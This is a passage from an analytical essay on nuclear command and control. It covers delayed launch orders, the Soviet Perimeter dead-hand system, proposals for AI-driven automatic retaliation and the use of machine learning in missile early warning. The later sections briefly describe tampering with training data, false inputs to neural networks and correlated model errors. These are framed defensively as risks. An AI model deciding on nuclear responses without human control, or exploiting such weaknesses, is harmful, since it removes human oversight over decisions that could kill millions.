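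That conclusion would be fair if the failures were independent, but they could have a common cause. In November 1961, the loss of communications itself caused the false alarm. Falcone and colleagues conceded that an enemy might make a fake attack look convincing on several systems and then disrupt communications, but argued that the delay would leave time to find another way to reach the crews, because there would have been no real attack to damage the network.

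This reply is weaker if a conventional war has already begun. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) expected most decisions about using nuclear weapons to come well into such a war. Much of the nuclear command network also serves conventional forces, so an enemy would probably be attacking it by then. A false alarm would then be especially believable, and it would be especially hard to send a cancellation.

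A cancellation also has to reach every crew. If ten crews hold the order and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is about 1 per cent. Knight-Boyle explains that five crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles and two of the five can launch them. If two of these crews missed the cancellation, they might launch all 50 missiles unless the others could stop them.

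The crews could not easily detect the mistake themselves. Knight-Boyle notes that launch officers in underground bunkers would have almost no information about why they had received an order. Submarines, which would carry out much of the delayed strike, are also the hardest forces to contact.

Simple message errors are also possible. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false missile alert and took 38 minutes to correct it by text message, although the military had detected no missile. The Hawaiian system was civilian and had no role in launching weapons, but the delay shows why a cancellation needs its own well-practised procedure.

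The procedure would also have to stop an enemy from forging a cancellation to prevent retaliation. Stricter checks would make forgery harder but create more ways for a genuine cancellation to fail. The president could instead make the order lapse unless someone confirmed a nuclear explosion. This would prevent a launch if a cancellation were lost after a false alarm, but explosion reports would have to be able to reach the crews even after an attack.

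### Would a president give the order more readily?

An order that the president can take back is easier to give. This is part of its appeal, because presidents who have that option are less tempted to order an irreversible launch. But it could also lead them to order strikes on warnings they would otherwise have ignored.

Suppose presidents would launch in 1 of every 100 serious false alarms if they could only order an immediate launch. Suppose also that, if they could order a delayed launch, they would never launch immediately but would give the delayed order in 50 of the 100. The delayed order would then reduce mistaken strikes only if fewer than 1 in 50 cancellations failed.

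| Share of cancellations that fail | Mistaken strikes per 100 serious false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 |

*With immediate launch as the only option, there would be 1 mistaken strike per 100.*

These numbers are invented, and neither Winnefeld nor Falcone and colleagues estimated how often presidents would use the delayed order. One of Falcone's co-authors was developing a wargame simulator for wars that a third party provokes. Such a game could test how readily players give an order they think they can cancel.

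Cancelling the order should be an easy decision if nothing has exploded, but a harder one after a single explosion of unknown origin. The president might have ordered a strike on Russia before learning that the bomb came from somewhere else. If the explosion also killed the president, a successor would have to find out about the order, establish who was responsible for the explosion and cancel the strike, all within a few hours. Winnefeld himself thought it would be very difficult to get a decision from a successor during an attack.

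### What an enemy might notice

Winnefeld wanted America's enemies to know that the option existed, because it could not deter them otherwise. But if a president had just used it after a false alarm, it would be better for them not to know, because an enemy that discovered a nuclear strike was due in three hours would have a strong reason to attack first.

Silo and submarine crews can receive an encrypted order without visibly changing what they do, but bombers taking off are much more visible. American bombers are also no longer on daily alert, so crews would first have to prepare them. Keeping the bombers on the ground would make a false alarm less dangerous, but the delayed strike would then depend more on the submarines.

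### Authority given in advance

Cold War presidents had earlier responded to the same fear of losing contact by giving some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle traces this practice to April 1956, when President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

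Officials soon worried that the authority was too broad. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Bundy's warning describes broader authority than Blair's account, in which commanders had to wait for confirmed nuclear strikes.

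From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changes, and Johnson told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces. Later amendments aimed to make the response less automatic.

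The last formal advance authority, which let NORAD's commander use low-yield weapons in air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that a president could still delegate the authority.

If communications broke down after a false alarm, crews with a delayed order would launch when the time came, whereas a commander with delegated authority who must first confirm a nuclear strike would find none and hold back. But delegation gives several people the power to start a nuclear war for years at a time, while a delayed order lasts only a few hours and the president chooses the targets.

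A delayed order could also weaken a safeguard against unauthorised launches. Submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch without outside codes until 1997. An American launch order now contains the codes that unlock the missiles, so sending it three hours early would give crews the codes three hours before they were due to launch. Sending the codes later in a second message would avoid this, but an attack could prevent that message from arriving.

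### What leaders could learn with more time

The best evidence that extra minutes help comes from false alarms. In November 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to establish that the attack on their screens was not real. This is evidence that more time helps warning officers determine whether an attack is real, but it does not show that a president with more time would choose a better response to a real attack.

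The value of extra time also depends on what information arrives during it. On Blair's timeline, a president who waited from minute 10 to minute 15 would receive the radar report. Waiting from minute 17 to minute 22 might improve predictions of where the missiles would land, but would probably bring no new kind of evidence. By minute 30, the president would know whether anything had exploded.

Over the following hours, leaders could learn which forces had survived on both sides, how much damage the attack had done and how allies were reacting. They might need longer to understand the enemy's aims. Some of the sensors and communications that normally provide this information could be gone.

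Chambers and colleagues described reducing time pressure as a means to better decisions, "not an end in itself". Bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information can also lead to mistakes, and more time does not necessarily correct them. Even perfect detection of a large missile attack would add only seconds or minutes to the time available for a decision. The extra time would be most useful if the president was the target and could use it to escape.

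Chambers and colleagues put more emphasis on preparation. They recommended regular exercises for the people likely to advise a president, because most of them had little experience with the procedures for using nuclear weapons. They also warned that an official who had attended only one exercise might rely on it too heavily in a real crisis. Their evidence was 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they described many of their conclusions as subjective.

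Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option of prompt launch. They considered a massive American strike in response to no threat extremely unlikely, and worried more that leaders would misread an enemy's actions during a real war. That danger is a reason to delay, because evidence about the enemy's intentions takes time to collect. But they also feared that a president would hesitate while the enemy prepared another nuclear strike. A retaliation order delayed by three hours could still punish the enemy, but would come too late to destroy any missiles launched in the meantime.

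## Automatic retaliation that waits for explosions

A president can give a delayed order only if they are still alive when the warning arrives. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, a system that could retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders before they gave an order. It required signs of nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact with the leadership, so a false report of incoming missiles could not set it off. David Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* traces the system to a fear among Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards that American missiles could kill them within minutes.

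### The chain of conditions

The best-known account of how Perimeter worked is by Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired magazine. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped to build the system. In this account, the chain has five steps:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant.
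2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor the country for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors report one, the system checks its communication links to the war room of the General Staff, the military high command. If a link still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because someone who could order retaliation is presumably alive.
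4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. The officers there launch command rockets, which broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Bruce Blair had described the technical side 16 years earlier in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), after interviewing Russians who designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed key details. By his account, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Without that message, the station cannot produce a valid launch order. If the other conditions are met, it sends the order through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting directly to the missiles, which can launch without any action by their own crews.

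American intelligence had watched a test of this relay but noticed nothing unusual. On 13 November 1984, a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and sent a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile left its silo about 40 minutes after the rocket took off and flew towards a test area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

Sources give different dates for when the system entered service. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that work began in 1974 and finished in 1985.

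### Did a person make the final decision?

It is unclear whether anyone in the bunker could have refused to launch. The strongest testimony for full automation comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. In a December 1992 interview included in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

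In Blair's version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. He doesn't say whether the team could decline to act. In Thompson's account, the officers on duty decide whether to launch. Hoffman also describes duty officers making this decision in his book *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. They could fire the command rockets if they had advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no contact with anyone. A passage in Daily Kos (2009), apparently also by Hoffman, adds that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but thought it was too risky to trust computers with the decision.

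These accounts may describe different parts of the same system. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, said in another interview that Dead Hand was one of two triggers for the command rockets, according to Rijmenants (2010). An automatic trigger could therefore have existed alongside a human-operated one. Alternatively, Korobushin may have been describing the rejected design, or may have left out the duty officers.

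Officers probably stayed in the chain. The accounts that include them are more detailed, and one comes from a man who worked on the system. Korobushin's remarks are brief, and the record of them comes from notes, not a transcript. Many later articles that mention officers repeat Thompson, so their number adds little evidence.

An officer in the chain would help only if he could recognise a mistake. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 warning because an American attack with five missiles made no sense. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have even less information, with only sensor reports of explosions, silent telephone lines and a checklist. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

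### What is known about Perimeter today

Russian officers have said Perimeter still exists but have revealed little about it. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. In 2018, Viktor Yesin, who had commanded those forces in the 1990s, said the system was working and that Russia had improved it, but he did not explain the improvements.

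The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. The published part of his remarks was about the command system as a whole. None of these statements establishes whether Perimeter still uses the same sensors, whether its officers can refuse to launch, or how often Russia has switched it on.

### How guaranteed retaliation could help leaders wait

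Perimeter's purpose, according to Yarynich, was partly to prevent a nuclear war. He and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads".

A leader who receives an uncertain warning may launch for fear of dying before the attack is confirmed. If retaliation will happen even after the leader's death, the leader can switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and the leader switches the system off. If it is real and the leader dies, the surviving missiles still launch.

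Guaranteed retaliation reduces *G*, the harm of waiting through a real attack, in the threshold formula. If answering a false alarm is ten times worse than waiting through a real attack, launching early is the better choice once the probability of an attack exceeds 91 per cent. If guaranteed retaliation makes waiting only a tenth as harmful as before, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

Winnefeld's delayed order could be carried out after a false alarm if the cancellation never arrived. Perimeter also avoids this weakness, because under its rules a loss of communications alone is not enough to trigger retaliation.

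But Perimeter protects only the launch order, not the missiles, so Soviet leaders who expected to lose most of their silos would still have had a reason to launch early. Korobushin's interview suggests that Soviet forces kept preparing to do so. He told Hines and colleagues that planners built the force for a retaliatory-meeting strike, in which missiles are launched before the attacker's warheads land.

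According to Korobushin, satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers would not consider the attack confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. He said that sending the order to every launch site took 13 seconds and that the missiles were ready to launch in 60 seconds. If leaders took ten minutes to decide after the radar report, the missiles could still have launched nearly three minutes before impact.

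This testimony favors Blair's view that the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning over Podvig's view that it did not. It doesn't prove what Soviet leaders would have chosen, because Korobushin described how the military built and prepared its forces. Russia's present doctrine also allows nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch, even though Perimeter reportedly still works. Guaranteed retaliation makes it easier to wait, but there is no good evidence that it persuaded Soviet or Russian leaders to do so.

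### How a mistake could satisfy every condition

Perimeter needs several conditions to hold at once, but each of them could arise without an American nuclear attack.

| Condition | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- |
| The system is on | A crisis, or a false warning that leads officials to switch it on |
| Sensors report a nuclear explosion | An accident with a Russian weapon, a terrorist bomb, an attack by another country or a sensor fault |
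| Contact with the General Staff is lost | The same explosion, a conventional attack, sabotage or an equipment failure |
| Officers launch the command rockets | Officers follow the checklist because they cannot find out what happened |

A single bomb in Moscow could both trigger the sensors and destroy the links to the General Staff. Suppose that the chance of an accidental or third-party nuclear explosion in Russia during a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and that communications have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000. If the explosion would cut communications half the time, the chance of both would be about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times higher.

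The 1968 bomber crash near Thule showed that the American command system had a similar weakness.

No published account of Perimeter includes a check on who caused the explosion, though the Cold War instructions to American commanders with advance authority did. Officers in the bunker would have little means of finding out. If terrorists destroyed Moscow while the system was on, the officers might launch at the United States.

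The type of sensor also matters, because an earthquake could shake seismic sensors and cut telephone lines but would not produce the light, radioactivity and overpressure that Korobushin described. When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, he replied only that the system was off and that officials would activate it in a crisis.

Keeping the system off in peacetime is probably its best protection against accidents, but this would not help in a crisis. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but said it clearly rose in a crisis. During a conventional war, attacks on command posts might already have cut the links to the General Staff, and a single nuclear explosion from any source could then be enough to trigger retaliation.

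### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A system that guarantees retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War. Thompson said in an interview with KPBS (2009) that even George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, was never told about it. Hoffman considered the secrecy a dangerous mistake. An American president who did not know about Perimeter could have wrongly believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

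According to The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson offered two explanations for Perimeter's secrecy besides the usual Soviet habit. Soviet officials worried that the United States might find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to restrain themselves. The second explanation makes sense because Perimeter could still make Soviet leaders more patient, even though secrecy kept it from influencing American leaders.

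Perimeter's existence is now public, so it may have some deterrent value. But an enemy cannot tell whether the system is on or would work after an attack.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Lowther was also co-author, with Derek Williams, of the defence of early launch, and McGiffin was then an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Lowther and McGiffin worried about weapons that could arrive quickly or escape detection. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take only six minutes to reach its target.

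They considered three other responses to this loss of time:

- making American forces more likely to survive a first strike
- attacking first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack
- placing missiles near enemy borders to put the enemy under the same pressure and encourage arms control

They said each had serious drawbacks. Their fourth option was a system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that artificial intelligence had many failures and said their main concern was the lack of time, not this particular solution.

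Despite the name, the proposal would automate launch on warning, whereas Perimeter automates retaliation after detonation. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the system would determine the response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

This difference weakens their argument. A system that responds to incoming weapons can't respond to a stealthy missile its sensors missed. Perimeter could, because it reacts to the explosion. The danger of undetected missiles is therefore a better argument for protecting the ability to retaliate after an attack than for automating the response to a warning.

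Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy, avoiding the Soviet mistake of keeping such a system secret.

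As safeguards, Lowther and McGiffin also proposed that several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on a result, and that a person would step in if they disagreed. The system would keep the existing practice of checking infrared data against radar. But algorithms that use the same data can all be wrong together. The June 1980 fault was in a device that sent out warning messages after NORAD had analysed the sensor data, so agreement among algorithms at the sensor stage would not have caught it.

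They said their design would not give artificial intelligence the authority to decide, because the president would already have chosen the responses. That is only partly true of the automatic mode. The president would have chosen a response to each imagined attack, but software would decide whether a real attack was under way and which imagined one it resembled. They described no delay during which the president could cancel the response. The automatic mode would also be hard to reconcile with America's pledge to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

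### The replies

In *Whither Skynet?*, published within a month of the original article, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, thought that Lowther and McGiffin had exaggerated the threat. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but he said it is slower over long distances and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, not the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades. He did not address the six-minute estimate for a hypersonic cruise missile.

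O'Brien's stronger objection was that a computer would probably cope no better than a person with missing and misleading reports. In a crisis, an enemy would try to feed false data to American sensors, and in a war it might destroy the sensors and communications. The program Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned, which mastered the board game Go, didn't face this problem because Go players can see every piece.

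He preferred simpler ways to preserve the ability to retaliate, such as more mobile command posts, an aircraft that could keep the president in the air for longer, and sealed letters like those British submarines carry. All of them would make it safer to wait, whereas an automatic response to a warning would leave no time to wait.

In an argument similar to Field's, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that a country whose forces can survive an attack can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike is possible only after a first strike has killed many Americans. This is true, but launching early would not save those people unless it destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

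In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that countries are more likely to accept risky automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. That fits the origins of Perimeter. It also means the countries most tempted to automate may be those with the weakest sensors and communications. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might also automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, in order to pressure an enemy.

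### Are automated threats more convincing?

A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, since the leader can always back down. A computer would carry out the threat without delay unless programmed otherwise. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether this makes automated threats more effective. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, two with the public and one with members of parliament (MPs).

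In all three, participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In a second version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some participants read that people would carry out this threat, and others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. The MPs read both versions, in random order.

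The scenario tests coercion, not retaliation after a nuclear attack. Russia uses the threat to protect an invasion, and NATO's use of conventional weapons is the trigger. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. The results therefore cannot show whether a secret system that waits for nuclear explosions would deter a nuclear attack.

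The table compares the automated threat with the same explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
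| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher (20% strongly opposed against 10.9%) | No significant difference | Higher, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The wording may explain part of the strong result in the first study. Participants given the automated threat read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might let someone override it. In the second study, the public still found the automated threat more credible but was no longer significantly more opposed to crossing the line.

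The MPs, by contrast, did not think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

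Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning was ignored, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, the average estimated chance of nuclear use rose by about 4 points with either kind of explicit threat.

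Schwartz and Horowitz think that the public's greater fear of accidents could discourage leaders from automating their threats, but could also frighten an opponent into giving way. The second idea seems to conflict with the earlier deterrence formula, in which the opponent should respond to how much more likely nuclear use is if it defies the threat than if it complies. In the first study, automation raised by 12.3 points the estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defied the threat, and by more than 13 the estimated chance of an accident even if NATO complied. Backing down would therefore have avoided no more risk than without automation, yet the public became more willing to do it.

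## What artificial intelligence changes in early warning

Lowther and McGiffin wanted software to choose the response to an attack. Most of the publicly known American and Chinese work concerns an earlier step, turning sensor data into a warning. Warning computers have sorted that data automatically for decades, using rules that engineers wrote. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts such rules, which always give the same answer to the same data, with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. A neural network may pick up patterns that no engineer thought of, but it is hard to find out why it reached a particular answer.

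### Which tasks software does now

Artificial intelligence could do five jobs in a warning system: detect a launch, classify it, fuse reports from several sources, summarise the result for commanders and advise on a response. The evidence that anyone uses it varies a lot from job to job.

American software already raises an alert when a heat signal or a trajectory passes a set threshold, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. The primer describes the use of newer pattern-recognition methods at this stage as a possibility. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to classify objects as missiles or non-missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. According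 to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the Space Force's framework for artificial intelligence includes, as an example of custom-built tools, systems that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats.

The Pentagon is still looking for fusion software to combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) issued a call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed on 24 September 2026. The software would display the combined data within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two, attach a confidence score to each alert and record where the data came from. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The call covers missile and space threats in general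 and does not show that such software is in use for nuclear warning.

Much less is known about the use of artificial intelligence for summaries and advice. American command centres have software that presents options to leaders quickly, but Saltini and colleagues do not show that it uses machine learning. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, called artificial intelligence "central" to modernising nuclear command and control, including decision support, but said that human judgement would remain the final authority. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, found contractors advertising for artificial intelligence engineers to work at STRATCOM, though job advertisements do not show what the contractors' software will do.

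Some claims about current use are inferences. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that advanced artificial intelligence is already entering nuclear command systems, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories. But those projects test language models on research tasks and for nuclear risks, not for use in warning centres. Saltini and colleagues also expect a new naval data link to use artificial intelligence, although its manufacturer does not mention the technology.

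The evidence about China comes mostly from research papers. Researchers linked to the military have built models that combine several sensors' measurements of a missile into one assessment. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has less Cold War equipment to adapt, so it could install new technology faster. There is even less evidence about Russia. Its officials have said they improved Perimeter and will keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but those statements do not show that Russian early warning uses machine learning.

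| Task | United States | China | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a launch | Automatic thresholds in service | Research on false alarms from infrared satellites and radars | That neural networks now make the first detection |
| Classifying it | Machine learning in development by 2024 | Research on recognising ballistic missiles | That operators depend on it |
| Fusing sources | Pentagon sought new software in 2026 | Research by authors linked to the military | That a fused verdict is the basis for nuclear warning |
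| Summarising for commanders | Chatbot reportedly used in conventional intelligence | Unclear | Use in a nuclear warning conference |
| Advising on a response | Software presents options; role of machine learning unclear | Unclear | That a model recommends nuclear retaliation |

### Fewer false alarms and more time

A faster classifier could remove harmless events before they reach a duty officer. Agahi describes two further uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, as NORAD's system already did in a simpler way in 1980. It could also check a sensor's readings for odd patterns that suggest the sensor is broken.

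These tools would have helped with some past false alarms more than others. A model trained on sunlit clouds might have rejected the five false detections that Petrov doubted in 1983. But in November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors were working properly and the false data entered the system elsewhere, so a better classifier for sensor data would not have helped. An AI program that monitored outgoing messages might have caught the random 2s in 1980, but so might ordinary software like that NORAD installed afterwards.

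Messmer hopes that faster analysis will give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The gain would be small in a surprise missile attack. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the missiles at minute 1 and the warning teams report at minute 4, so even instant analysis would save only about three minutes. The missiles would not come into the radars' view any sooner. Chambers and colleagues likewise expected perfect detection to add only seconds or minutes.

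Software that correctly interpreted an enemy's preparations could provide more time before a launch. The company Rhombus Power sells such predictions. Its officials say it helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that suspicious movements at Pakistani bases were not a nuclear escalation. The New Republic also reports that about 25,000 of the company's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78 per cent. Without details of what the predictions were about and how easy they were, that figure is little evidence of how well the company could predict a nuclear attack.

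Leaders may also receive more information than they can use. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm decision-makers during a crisis and make their existing blind spots worse. Even if a tool speeds up analysis, the president can lose the time saved by having more information to consider.

### What Chinese analysts expect

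According to Richter and Tom, several Chinese analysts believe that artificial intelligence in early-warning sensors can improve the data, help tell real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions. One source for this is a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun on the military use of artificial intelligence.

A 2021 technical paper proposed combining several successive radar scans near a target's predicted position, because random noise is unlikely to keep appearing where a real missile should be. A 2019 study examined why infrared satellites report launches that have not happened. A third study, by researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, tried to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing sensor data.

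Richter and Tom think China may be choosing this technology instead of a strict requirement for dual phenomenology, because better software would not slow its counterstrike. But a country could do both. Better software also cannot remove the danger described by Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, who argued in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when the major powers keep their nuclear forces at higher readiness.

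### Almost no attacks to learn from

No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so there are no recordings of such an attack for a model to learn from. There are many recordings of missile tests and of conventional missiles in recent wars. A model can learn from these what a rocket motor looks like, but not what a large nuclear attack would look like across a whole network of sensors, some of which the attacker may be destroying.

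Developers therefore have to simulate attacks. Falcone and colleagues explain that a simulation depends on intelligence about the enemy's missiles, so any mistake in that intelligence carries over into the model. There may be too few real launches to reveal the mistake. They give the example of a model that fits known Russian and Chinese missiles too closely and misclassifies a new North Korean one.

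Software that removes false tracks has a related weakness. It filters out tracks whose combination of speed, shape and altitude does not match what it has learned about missiles, so it could discard a real attack by a new weapon that flies differently.

Messmer also notes that a model trained mostly on peacetime data, or on other kinds of crisis, may misread signals in a nuclear crisis. In such a crisis, each side disperses its forces, operates its radars differently, and reacts to the other. Events that are rare in the training data could become common when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

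A warning system's high accuracy in peacetime gives little assurance that it would detect an attack. In the earlier probability example, with an attack in 1 of every 10 million periods, a program that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.99999 per cent of the time but would miss every attack. Falcone and colleagues fear that operators who see a real system correctly report "no attack" day after day will come to trust it too much.

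Someone could tamper with a neural network's training data or feed the finished network false inputs. Older systems can be deceived too, but they follow written rules that engineers can read to find out why a system gave a wrong answer. With a neural network, engineers may not be able to tell in the minutes available whether a strange result comes from enemy interference, a broken sensor or a real missile of an unfamiliar type.

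### How two confirmations can become one

If one model interprets data from both infrared satellites and radars, a fault in the model can make both appear to have detected an attack, even though the instruments are independent.

Two separate models can still make the same error. Suppose one is trained on simulated infrared data and the other on simulated radar data, and both simulations use the same intelligence estimates. If the simulations contain many submarine-launched missiles and few research rockets, both models could classify a research rocket like the one launched from Norway in 1995 as an attack. The satellite would correctly detect a rocket motor and the radar would correctly track a rocket, but both models would identify it as a weapon based on the same assumptions.

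The models can also influence each other during an alarm. If a satellite report makes the radar software accept a weaker signal in that part of the sky, any resulting radar detection depends partly on the satellite report and is weaker confirmation than an independent detection would be.

Even a few shared errors can outweigh a large improvement in the sensors. The table uses the peacetime figures from the earlier probability example and assumes that the software detects real attacks as well as before.

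| Change in satellite false alarms | Share that also mislead the radar software | Probability of a real attack when both report one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None beyond chance | About 50% |
| Halved | None beyond chance | About 66% |
| Halved | A further 1 in 100 | About 15% |
| Reduced by 91% | A further 1 in 100 | About 50% |

In the third row, an alarm that both sensors reported would be much less trustworthy than before. Commanders might still reasonably conclude that the system had improved, because they would see half as many false alarms from the satellites. The software would have to remove about 91 per cent of the satellites' false alarms to make up for a shared error in 1 out of 100.

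Shared errors can also hide a real attack. If two independent sensors each miss 1 attack in 100, both will miss the same attack about once in 10,000. But if neither model recognises a new type of missile, both could miss every attack that uses it.

No published test measures how often military warning models make the same mistakes, but language models from different companies can. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Missile classifiers do a different task, and two military systems might share less training data than language models do. Still, buying the second model from another company would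 be weak evidence that its errors were independent.

Summaries can also make a single report look like several. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one program summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents about one invented event. This would be a new form of the November 1979 alarm, but officers might see less reason to check the direct sensor data when three fluent documents agree.

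A software prediction of an enemy's intentions could also be counted as a second confirmation of an attack. Strategic intelligence is one of the three sources in the two-out-of-three rule that Blair attributed to NORAD. If software supplied that intelligence, a mistaken prediction and one faulty sensor could together produce high confidence in an attack.

### Whether operators would notice

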